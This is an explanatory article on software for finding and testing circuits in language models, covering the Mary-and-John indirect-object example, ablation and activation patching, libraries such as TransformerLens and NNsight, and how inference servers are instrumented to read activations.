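# Software tools for finding and intervening on circuits in language models

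## What a circuit is and what the tools do with it

A circuit is the part of a neural network that produces a particular behaviour, represented as a graph of internal units and the connections between them. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks do by examining their internal computations. Researchers first looked for circuits in image classifiers, largely by hand, and later in language models. Software now does much of the searching. It records what happens inside a model, estimates which units matter to the behaviour, draws the graph and alters the model to check whether the graph is right.

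Researchers often study circuits for safety reasons. An accurate circuit shows how a model produced its output, including steps that never appear in the text, whereas a behavioural test shows only what the model did on the inputs testers thought to try.

### How a transformer becomes a graph

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block transforms the vector at each position separately.

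Every component reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, the vector at the end of the stack is

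x₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where x₀ is the embedding, a₁ is the summed output of the first layer's heads, m₁ is the output of its MLP block, and so on. A final matrix turns the vector at the last position into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Higher logits mean higher probabilities for the next token. (The model also rescales the stream before each reading. Most analyses treat that rescaling as a constant, which is convenient and slightly wrong.)

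Because the components' outputs are added together, a head in layer 9 can read what a head in layer 2 wrote, unless something in between cancels it. This makes the model a graph whose nodes are the components, with an edge from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small has 156 components, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of edges on the order of 10,000. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines five somewhat larger models, which have between 234 and 1,188 components each.

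Intervening on a node is less precise than intervening on an edge. As *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines them, replacing a node's output changes the input to every later component that reads it, while replacing that output along one edge changes the input to only one of those components.

A circuit is a subgraph, together with the claim that it is responsible for some behaviour. Researchers can test that claim by switching off everything outside the subgraph and checking whether the behaviour survives. Some circuits describe a whole task, over a dataset of similar prompts, while others describe how the model arrived at one token on one prompt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate lines of research. A single-prompt graph does not by itself justify conclusions about the whole task, though it is easy to read it that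 way.

### Neurons and features

Components are coarse units. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, each a single number in the block's hidden layer. Neurons could serve as finer nodes, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so an edge into one of them explains very little. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

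One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has dimensions by giving each a direction nearly at right angles to the others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five synthetic inputs into two dimensions. The networks kept only the two most important inputs when all five were active most of the time. They stored more when each input was rarely active. This caused some interference between inputs, but only occasionally, because two were seldom active at once.

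If that is how language models work too, the useful units are directions and not neurons. A feature, in this sense, is a direction in a model's activations that tends to stand for one recognisable thing. To find features, Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Nearly all the f's are zero on any given token. In the run they studied most closely, they extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons.

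Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis, and polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bricken and colleagues give the counterexample of a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each calling for a different next token. The average loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one situation and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favours the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

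A newer objection is that neurons were never as bad as people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured neurons inside the MLP block, before the block projects them back into the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits over these units were about 100 times smaller than circuits over the block's outputs. With a better scoring method, roughly 200 neurons accounted almost perfectly for subject-verb agreement, which matches what sparse autoencoder features achieve. The test sentences were simple templates, so this is weaker evidence than it might seem. But neurons need no extra training, whereas a feature dictionary does, and it reconstructs the activations imperfectly. Features are still usually easier to name.

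### The running example: Mary and John

The standard test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave GPT-2 small unfinished sentences on this pattern:

- *After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to*

The right next token is "Mary". The task suits circuit work because the answer is a single token, the template varies in controlled ways, and there is earlier work to compare with. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives these reasons for choosing it again.

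Most methods need a second prompt that differs in just the detail the answer depends on:

- *After Mary and John went to the park, Mary gave a drink to*

Now the answer is "John". The first sentence is the clean prompt and the second is the corrupted one. Comparing the two runs isolates the parts of the model that track who is giving, and hides the parts that do the same thing in both runs, such as those that predict a name after "to". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of corruption determines what the comparison traces. If a third name replaces the giver's ("Alice gave a drink to"), the comparison picks out units that detect whether any name is repeated.

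The usual measure of success is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Wang and colleagues found a mean of 3.56 over 100,000 clean prompts. A difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

They then worked backwards from the output, looking at each step for the heads that fed the ones they had already found. The resulting circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero.

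| Class | Heads | Role in the clean sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | At "went", record that the token before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Also detect the repeat, using what the previous token heads left at "went" |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the end of the sentence, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
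| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Contribute little until someone disables the name movers, then mostly take over the copying |

The clearest evidence for this account comes from the S-inhibition heads. Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but replaced the outputs of those four heads with the ones they produce when the two names swap roles, as in the corrupted sentence above. The mean logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model favoured "John" about as firmly as it had favoured "Mary". They could also separate two signals in the heads' outputs. Reversing only the information about the position of the first "John" had the larger effect, taking the difference to −0.99,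 while reversing only the information about which name it is took it to 1.77.

The model kept 87% of its logit difference when every head outside the circuit was switched off. But the experiments left the MLP blocks running, and the model fails at the task if all the MLP blocks after the first are disabled. The circuit therefore includes only attention heads and leaves a good deal of the computation unexplained.

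### Three ways to switch a unit off

"Switched off" needs a definition, because a unit inside a network always outputs something. Ablation means removing a unit's contribution by overwriting its output, and the usual replacements are these:

- Zero ablation sets the output to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value the unit takes on another input, often the corrupted prompt.

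Setting a unit's output to zero is the simplest method but probably the worst, because later components may rely on the unit's average output as a fixed offset. Wang and colleagues also found that it gave noisy results. The other two methods keep the model nearer its normal range, but they remove less information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that they delete only what varies across the chosen prompts.

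That makes the choice of prompts part of the experiment. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences from the IOI templates with three unrelated names, which removes the repetition and keeps the grammar. Averaging over IOI sentences would have kept the repetition, since every one of them repeats a name. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image model, reports that researchers often leave such choices unstated even though the outcome depends on them.

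### Direct and total effect

Ablating a unit also changes what later units do. Suppose node A feeds both node B and the output, and B also feeds the output. A adds 3 to the logit difference. B adds nothing while A is working and 3 when A's contribution is missing.

Setting A to zero while holding B at its original value lowers the output from 3 to 0, so A's direct effect is 3. If B can recompute when A is set to zero, the output stays at 3, so A's total effect is zero. Suppose instead that A adds nothing to the output itself, and B adds 3 only when A is active. A's direct effect is then zero and its total effect is 3. The S-inhibition heads are mostly like A in this second case, since they work through the name movers.

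The compensating B is a simplified form of a toy model in *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), and real models behave similarly. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. McGrath and colleagues removed whole attention layers from a 7-billion-parameter model and found that, for the middle layers, later parts of the network compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same kind of repair after ablating single heads on ordinary training text, though the amount varied greatly from token to token. Possibly 30% of the repair came simply from the rescaling step that most analyses treat as constant.

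A small total effect is weak evidence that a unit does nothing. Tools also differ in which effect they measure. Ordinary ablation measures the total effect, while attribution graphs show direct contributions, so the same head can rank high on one measure and low on the other.

### What the software does

Circuit software has to do four things, and the IOI example requires all of them. It reads activations, for instance by saving what each of the 144 heads writes at the last position. It scores units and edges, so that heads 9.6 and 9.9 stand out. It displays the results so that a person can see that several heads all attend to "Mary" and decide to call them name movers. Finally, it intervenes by overwriting chosen activations, to check that the logit difference changes as it should if the proposed circuit is correct. Few tools do all four equally well, so researchers tend to combine them.

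The three main families of methods differ at the scoring step. Activation patching uses a clean and a corrupted prompt to measure the effect of each unit, and in its exact form it needs a separate run of the model for every unit. Gradient attribution uses the same kind of prompt pair but estimates the effects of all units or edges at once. One common version, described in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024), takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Transcoder-based attribution graphs need only one prompt, but they also need auxiliary networks already trained to imitate the model's MLP blocks. They produce a graph of the features that led to that prompt's next token.

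## Libraries for reading and changing activations

A language model's ordinary interface takes in text and returns logits, but does not give access to the activations in between. Researchers read and change activations with hooks, which are functions attached to points inside the model. A hook receives the activation passing through its point and can return a different one. PyTorch, the Python library that runs most open models, has built-in hooks, but they are tedious to use and easy to get wrong, which is why most of the libraries below exist.

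### Caching one activation and overwriting it

The example below uses TransformerLens, one of the two standard libraries for this work. The code runs the model on the corrupted IOI prompt, saves the activations, and inserts one of them into a run on the clean prompt.

```python
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
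clean = "After Mary and John went to the park, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "After Mary and John went to the park, Mary gave a drink to"

_, cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted)

def overwrite(activation, hook):
    activation[:, -1] = cache["blocks.8.hook_out"][:, -1]
    return activation

logits = model.run_with_hooks(
    clean, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.8.hook_out", overwrite)])

mary, john = model.tokenizer.encode(" Mary John")
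print(logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john])
```

The first call loads GPT-2 small and sets up a named hook point at each place a user might want to inspect. `run_with_cache` attaches a copying function at those points, runs the prompt once, and returns the logits and the cache, a dictionary of everything it copied. The cache entry for `blocks.8.hook_out` is the residual stream as it leaves layer 8, with one row of 768 numbers for each token.

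`run_with_hooks` attaches `overwrite` at the same point, runs the model on the clean prompt, and then detaches the function. Layers 0 to 8 compute as usual. When layer 8 finishes, `overwrite` receives its output and replaces the last token's row with the row saved from the corrupted run. Layer 9 and the layers after it then compute from the altered stream.

The last token after layer 8 is a good place to try this, because the S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 have written their signal there and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 have not yet read it. If Wang and colleagues' account of the circuit is right, the printed logit difference should turn negative. The swap requires the two prompts to have the same number of tokens, so that the rows line up.

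Choosing the wrong hook point produces no error message. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure*, the reference page for hook point names, lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the residual stream after attention and once as the attention block's own output. The first equals the second plus the incoming residual stream, so anyone patching there should check which one the cache holds.

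Plain PyTorch hooks leave more to the user, who has to find the right module inside the model, remember to remove the hook, and know the format of the module's output. Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that the output format caused problems in 2025, when an update to HuggingFace's Transformers library, the usual source of open model code, made Llama and Qwen layers return a tensor (an array of numbers) instead of a tuple containing one. Much existing code used `output[0]` to get the tensor out of the tuple. On a bare tensor, the same expression selects the first prompt in the batch, so the code still runs but the experiment is wrong.

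### TransformerLens and its change of design

Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team because he was frustrated with the public tools. He modelled its interface on Garcon, Anthropic's internal tool. Until 2026, the library reimplemented every model it supported using a single class, `HookedTransformer`. It converted each model's published weights to fit this standard transformer, so a script written for GPT-2 would work on Llama with the same hook names.

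The conversion also rewrote the weights by default, to make them easier to analyse. Layer normalisation, the rescaling step before each component, subtracts the mean from a vector, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned offset β. If x̂ is the vector after the first two operations, the matrix W and bias b that come next compute

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = W′x̂ + b′, where W′ = W·diag(γ) and b′ = Wβ + b

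where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The library stored W′ and b′ and dropped γ and β. It also centred the weights that write to the residual stream, which is harmless because the next normalisation would subtract the mean anyway. Finally, it centred the output matrix, which shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount. The score for "Mary" changes, but the difference between "Mary" and "John" stays the same, and so do the probabilities.

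These rewrites preserve the model's output but change its internals, which can affect an experiment. A fourth rewrite moves each head's constant value bias into the layer's output bias, which is valid because a head's attention weights sum to one. Setting a head's output to zero removes this constant in the original weights but not in the rewritten ones, so the same zero-ablation script can give different results for the same model.

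The larger problem was that the old design was hard to maintain, though the library's lead maintainer calls it beautiful in theory (Larson, 2026, *TransformerLens 3.0*). Each new architecture needed a substantial reimplementation, any departure from the HuggingFace version could be a bug, and support for new models fell behind the field. Version 2.0 covered roughly two dozen model families.

Version 3.0, released on 17 April 2026, instead keeps the HuggingFace model as it is and wraps it in `TransformerBridge`. A short adapter for each architecture identifies the model's embedding, attention blocks and other modules, and the bridge attaches uniformly named hook points to them. Contributors now write an adapter for each architecture instead of reimplementing it.

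At release the bridge covered 48 architectures and 9,000 models, and it now covers more than 50 architectures, according to TransformerLens. Not all of those models have been checked individually, because one adapter makes a whole family loadable. Testing of the listed models is still under way, according to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models*. For example, the commit history in TransformerLens' *A library for mechanistic interpretability of GPT-style language models* shows that developers checked the adapter for one Qwen family on a tiny test model and listed the 35-billion-parameter versions as awaiting larger hardware. Support for Mamba, which isn't a transformer, is experimental.

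`HookedTransformer` is deprecated but still works throughout version 3. According to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*, it is scheduled for removal in the next major version. Short model names such as "gpt2" now trigger a warning, and old hook names like `hook_resid_pre` remain as aliases for the new ones. Version 3 dropped four loading options, including the one for splitting a model across several GPUs, though multi-GPU loading returned around August 2026, according to the commit history.

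The bridge does not rewrite the original weights, and this is the change most likely to surprise users. An old notebook moved to the bridge may run without errors but produce different activations. Calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading fixes this by applying the old rewrites, as described in the TransformerLens migration guide. Anyone comparing new results with ones published before 2026 probably needs this call.

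### NNsight and the NDIF servers

NNsight, the other standard library, never reimplemented anything. It wraps an existing PyTorch model, and the user writes ordinary Python inside a tracing block. With the same two prompts, the IOI swap looks like this:

```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("openai-community/gpt2", dispatch=True)

with model.trace(corrupted):
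    saved = model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1].save()

with model.trace(clean):
    model.transformer.h[8].output[:, -1] = saved
    logits = model.output.logits.save()
```

NNsight records the lines inside each block instead of running them immediately. It then starts the forward pass and runs each line when the model reaches the relevant module, so the user has to write the steps in the order the model performs them. When the block ends, NNsight discards anything not marked with `.save()`. Users can also call `backward()` inside the block and read the gradient at any internal value.

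An experiment recorded with NNsight can also run on another machine. Adding `remote=True` sends it to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that keeps large models loaded and shares its GPUs among researchers. NDIF returns the saved values, and the user doesn't need to download or host the model. Access keys are free, and the hosted models include several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. For someone who wants to study a 70-billion-parameter model from a laptop, this is NNsight's clearest advantage over TransformerLens, which has no equivalent service. However, remote users can study only the models NDIF has chosen to load.

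NNsight works with any PyTorch model, including small networks that users write themselves, while TransformerLens needs an adapter for each architecture. But NNsight keeps each model's original module names. The layers are `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so a script written for one fails on the other.

Dumas wrote nnterp, a thin layer over NNsight that uses the same names for the parts of more than 50 model variants, so that `layers_output[5]` means the same thing in all of them. When nnterp loads a model, it checks that outputs have the expected shapes, that attention weights sum to one, and that interventions change the result. These checks caught the HuggingFace tuple bug on the first day. Dumas calls them sanity checks because they could still miss subtler errors.

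When Dumas compared the two libraries in 2025, TransformerLens offered consistent names but risked departing from the original model, while NNsight kept the original model but had inconsistent names. The bridge has since removed most of this trade-off. *Survey of tools for mechanistic interpretability of transformer language models* (Nakauchi, 2026) recommended NNsight for very large models and for new architectures. The recommendation for very large models still holds, but the case for using NNsight with new architectures has been much weaker since TransformerLens version 3.

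For circuit work on a handful of components, choosing between TransformerLens and NNsight is now partly a matter of preference. TransformerLens has ready-made names for the places circuit researchers usually look, such as attention patterns and the separate query, key and value vectors. NNsight allows more unusual edits but requires the user to know the model's code. Some tools work with either library, including circuit-tracer, which builds attribution graphs.

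There is little evidence on speed, and none of it is independent. Dumas cites an analysis by NNsight's developers, who found that NNsight was at least as fast as TransformerLens and used less memory. That comparison predates the bridge. In a second test, the developers of *vLLM-Lens*, a competing tool, generated 1,000 completions with OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and saved one layer's residual stream at every token. TransformerLens took about 5.5 times as long as plain HuggingFace code with hooks. They don't say which version of TransformerLens they used, so the bridge may do better. These differences matter little at the scale of the IOI example, which uses a small model and a 14-token sentence.

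### pyvene and Penzai

In pyvene, a library from Stanford, the user describes interventions in a configuration that names the layer, the component and the kind of change, and the library wraps the model accordingly. The configuration makes an experiment easy to save and share. pyvene can also train an intervention, for example by searching for the direction in a layer that carries a given piece of information. Its developers began connecting it to NDIF in 2024, and pyvene's *NDIF Integration* described the link that year as unfinished.

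Penzai, from Google DeepMind, is for models written in JAX, Google's alternative to PyTorch. It represents a model as a tree of data that the user can print, search and edit. To save or change an activation, the user selects a part of the tree and inserts a new piece there, instead of attaching a hook. Penzai works only on models that someone has rebuilt in its form, a limitation the old TransformerLens also had.

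### Why inference servers are hard to instrument

All the libraries so far run a model roughly as its programmers wrote it. Companies that serve models to the public instead use inference servers, of which the main open-source ones are vLLM and SGLang. These are much faster, and the vLLM-Lens developers say HuggingFace's code runs at roughly a tenth of vLLM's speed. Circuit research would benefit from that speed because exact activation patching takes so many runs. But the methods that make the servers fast also break the assumptions behind a simple hook. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, an undated post by the interpretability company Goodfire, explains the main difficulties.

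An inference server merges requests from many users as they arrive, so a hook receives activations for all their tokens in one long list, rather than in an array with one row per prompt as in ordinary code. Additional code must then match each token to its request. The server also splits long prompts into chunks, so one prompt's activations may arrive in several batches.

For large models, the server splits each layer's weights across several GPUs, so a hook on one GPU may read only part of an activation. If the hook runs after the GPUs have combined their results, every GPU has an identical copy, and a naive hook saves all of them.

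The server also uses CUDA graphs, which are recordings of the exact sequence of GPU operations. Replaying a recording saves the time of launching each operation separately, but it skips the Python code, so ordinary hooks don't run. The sample code in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) turns CUDA graphs off, which sacrifices some speed. It then reads the last row of the flattened list. This works for the single prompt in the example, but with several prompts in the batch, it would return the last token of only one of them.

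Changing activations is harder than reading them. *OrigaMI* (2026) gives the example of a method that tests the activation at one layer and, depending on the result, adds a vector at a later layer during the same pass. The server has to do the read and the write in the right order and at the right places for that one request, while also processing other users' requests.

Several plug-ins can now read or edit activations in vLLM. IBM's plug-in, described in *vLLM Hook v1* (2026), does both without turning off CUDA graphs. vLLM-Lens uses vLLM's own records of where each request begins and ends to edit activations for one request's tokens without affecting other requests. In a test on OPT-30B, it ran about 20% slower than vLLM without extraction, but 8.1 times faster than HuggingFace code and 10.6 times faster than NNsight's vLLM version. Its developers add that a newer NNsight version matched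 its speed on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. They had also tuned vLLM-Lens on the cluster where they ran the comparison. vLLM-Lens gives access only to the residual stream, which isn't enough for finding individual attention heads.

How much reading activations slows a model depends heavily on the software. vLLM has a built-in method for extracting hidden states, and the developers of DMI, a rival tool, compared the two on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. With 32 prompts at a time, the built-in method cut prompt-processing speed by 41.7%, while DMI cut it by 2.7% and captured about 13 times as much data per token. With one prompt at a time, the gap was much smaller, with cuts of 20.4% for the built-in method and 14.0% for DMI. These figures exclude the time needed to save the data.

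### interp-engine and Goodfire's trillion-parameter run

Neuronpedia, a website for exploring model internals, was running several models on NNsight in January 2026, according to *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna et al., 2026). By August it had built its own replacement, interp-engine. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026), the launch post of 31 August, describes a system that uses vLLM by default and adds 34 standard points for reading and writing activations, with the same names across architectures.

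For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Lin reports more than 40 times the throughput of HuggingFace's code and about 7 times the speed in a demonstration of one of the site's analysis tools. The throughput figure is probably the better guide to performance on a busy server, and the speed figure to how long one person waits for an answer. Neuronpedia's team also compared the outputs for more than 50 models with those of HuggingFace and other interpretability engines, and found errors in some of the other engines. The team has published its validation scripts, so others can repeat the comparison.

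Goodfire's engineers had the narrower aim of training a sparse autoencoder on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with about a trillion parameters. They needed one layer's activations on 3 billion tokens, which would take nearly a year to collect at Goodfire's naive rate of 100 tokens a second.

The engineers modified SGLang to capture the residual stream just after the GPUs had combined their results, so there were no fragments to reassemble. They did without CUDA graphs, which help mostly with generating text, because they only needed the model to read existing text. To keep the model from sitting idle while data moves off the GPU, the modified server first copies each activation to a spare area of GPU memory, which is quick. A separate process then moves it to ordinary memory, and another sorts the tokens back into documents and writes them to disk.

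Goodfire measured this running at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs. Ten such machines would finish the job in about six hours, while a simpler approach would take most of a week on the same hardware. The compressed data for a single layer came to about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token. Saving every layer would take many times more storage, which is one reason researchers rarely cache all of a large model's activations. Goodfire later used the same modified server to change the model's features while the model was reasoning.

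Inference servers run only the forward pass, which is a major limitation for circuit research because gradient methods also need a backward pass. Researchers still use TransformerLens, NNsight or plain PyTorch for those methods.

### The libraries side by side

| Library | Access method | Model coverage | Gradients | Remote execution | Maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens 3 | Named hooks on a wrapped HuggingFace model | Over 9,000 models in 50+ architectures, not all checked | Yes | No | Active; version 3.0 in April 2026 |
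| NNsight | Recorded Python code, run during the forward pass | Any PyTorch model | Yes | Yes, through NDIF | Active; version 0.8.4 in November 2026 |
| nnterp | Standard names on top of NNsight | 50+ model variants | Yes, through NNsight | Planned in 2025 | In use at Neuronpedia in January 2026 |
| pyvene | Configuration listing the interventions | PyTorch models | Yes | NDIF link unfinished in 2024 | Unclear |
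| Penzai | Edits to a model stored as a tree | JAX models rebuilt in its format | Yes | No | Unclear |
| vLLM-Lens | Plug-in for vLLM, residual stream only | Large open models that run on vLLM | No | On the user's own servers | In development |
| interp-engine | 34 standard points, on vLLM by default | 50+ validated models | Not advertised | On the user's own servers; also runs Neuronpedia's tools | Active; first version in August 2026 |

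## Activation patching and automated search

The code examples in the previous section replaced one activation and printed one logit difference. Researchers looking for a circuit repeat that swap for every head, layer or connection they want to test, and compare the results. This is activation patching, and many other ways of finding circuits automate or approximate it.

### Three runs and a score

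Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt, saving its activations and the logit difference.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwriting one unit's activation with the saved clean value, and record the new logit difference.

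Only step 3 changes from one unit to the next, so testing all 144 heads of GPT-2 small takes 146 runs. The score for each unit is the share of the lost behaviour that the patch recovers:

score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 1 in the patched run. The score is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so patching this one unit recovers half the gap between the two prompts.

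Most scores fall between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. Restoring a negative name mover, which pushes down the right answer, might move the logit difference from −1 to −1.4, for a score of −0.1. Scores become meaningless when the two prompts give nearly the same logit difference, because the denominator is close to zero. If the clean value is 1.0 and the corrupted value is 0.9, a trivial change of 0.2 produces a score of 2, so a few such pairs can dominate an average.

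Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with coarse units. Patching the residual stream at each layer and token position in turn shows roughly where the relevant information is. Patching individual heads and MLP blocks then narrows the search, and patching single connections comes last.

### Restoring and breaking

The procedure above, called denoising, copies clean activations into a corrupted run and checks whether the behaviour comes back. This tests whether a unit is sufficient to restore the behaviour. The earlier code examples used the reverse procedure, noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run and checks whether the behaviour fails. This tests whether the unit is necessary to keep the behaviour.

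These tests can pick out different units. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with three units, A, B and C, of which only C feeds the output. C works only if A and B both have their clean values (an AND gate) or if at least one of them does (an OR gate).

| Patch | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Restore A or B alone | No effect | Behaviour returns |
| Restore C | Behaviour returns | Behaviour returns |
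| Break A or B alone | Behaviour fails | No effect |
| Break C | Behaviour fails | Behaviour fails |

Someone who only restores inputs one at a time will miss both inputs to an AND gate, because restoring either one does nothing while the other is still corrupted. Someone who only breaks inputs one at a time will miss both inputs to an OR gate, because breaking either one does nothing while the other still has its clean value.

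Heimersheim and Nanda also give a more concrete example of an AND gate, an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination raises the score of "Prize". Breaking finds the head, the neuron and both words. Restoring finds only the neuron, since neither word is enough without the other. The neuron's clean activation already contains what the head contributed, so restoring it brings the behaviour back while the head is still corrupted. A high restoring score for a late unit is therefore no evidence that the earlier units don't matter.

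A name mover head and its backup heads act roughly like an OR gate. Suppose the name mover adds 2 to the logit difference, and the backup heads compensate for 70% of the drop when someone breaks it. That is about the share McGrath and colleagues measured for whole attention layers. Breaking the name mover then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. A search will probably still find the name mover, but may rank it below a less important head that has no backup.

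To find the IOI backup heads, Wang and colleagues disabled the three name movers, repeated their search, and selected the eight heads with the largest direct effect on the output. Four of these closely resemble ordinary name movers. The other four behave less typically, including two that attend to both names equally and copy both. A search that tests one head at a time in the intact model can easily miss backup heads.

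### How the metric changes the result

Logit difference is probably the best single metric for exploring a circuit, because a head that adds 1 to it does so more or less regardless of what the other heads contribute. However, according to Heimersheim and Nanda, adding 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its starting probability.

Measuring patching effects by probability can also hide units that work against the right answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's IOI experiments, the corrupted prompt left "Mary" with an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant a drop of about 0.027. Negative name mover 11.10 lowered the probability by only 0.022, so this metric did not detect it. The logit difference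 detected both negative name movers. With a stronger corruption that replaced all the names, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the probability metric detected neither.

Accuracy has a similar problem. If several heads each contribute a little, restoring any one of them may leave the wrong name ranked first, so they all score zero. Or restoring one head may be just enough to raise the right name above the wrong one, and that head is credited with the whole effect.

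Logit difference can also mislead, because it can rise when a patch only damages the model. On the corrupted prompt, the model usually assigns high probability to the wrong answer, so damage that makes its predictions more uniform lowers that answer's logit and raises the logit difference. Checking the two logits separately reveals this. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several metrics, which takes almost no compute compared with running the model, and relying mainly on logit difference when the metrics give different results.

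### How the corruption changes the result

The two main ways to corrupt a prompt are to replace the key words with similar ones, as in the IOI pair, and to add random noise to their embeddings. Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt. Meng and colleagues used it in a 2022 study of factual recall, which concluded that models retrieve facts mainly in their early and middle MLP layers.

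Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They saw the same clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but it almost disappeared with word replacement. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. They don't claim that the noise results are false, and replacement gave the sharper peak on some arithmetic tasks.

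Their IOI results suggest why the methods differ. On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When they swapped the names, the pattern stayed the same with the roles reversed. When they added noise, the name movers put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only about half the behaviour after noise (a score of 0.49), but all of it after word replacement (1.04). The noise seems to have disrupted the circuit itself as well as removing the information the circuit uses. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but it is a good reason to prefer replacement whenever suitable words exist.

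The results also depend on which words are changed. When Zhang and Nanda changed only the second "John" and measured logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed "Mary" and the first "John" to random names, they found all three name movers with almost every combination of metric and corruption method. Random names change the information that name movers copy, while changing only the second "John" leaves both names in the sentence.

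None of these experiments flagged a head clearly outside the published circuit, but each missed a good part of it, so it is worth trying several corruptions. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using small changes while exploring, to learn what each unit tracks, and a wide range of changes when testing a finished circuit.

### Building prompt pairs

Both prompts in a pair need the same number of tokens, because patching copies activations by position. In the clean IOI sentence, the second "John" is token 10, "gave" is token 11 and "a" is token 12. If the corrupted sentence used a name that GPT-2 splits into two tokens, "gave" would move to position 12. Patching position 12 would then overwrite the activation for "gave" with the one for "a", and the score would be meaningless. Wang and colleagues avoided this by using only names, places and objects that are single tokens.

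Some software accepts prompts of unequal length. The library in *reward-lens* (2026), which is for studying the models that score chatbot answers during training, cuts the longer set of activations to the length of the shorter one. This prevents an error, but positions after the texts diverge may not correspond.

Writing prompt pairs by hand is manageable for IOI but tedious for almost all other tasks. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes CircuitKIT, a library that builds the pairs from a table of data. The user writes a template for each prompt and each answer, with column names as placeholders. For a table of countries and capitals, for example, the clean template could be "The capital of COUNTRY is", and the corrupted template could take its country from another column. CircuitKIT fills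 in the templates row by row and compares the token counts.

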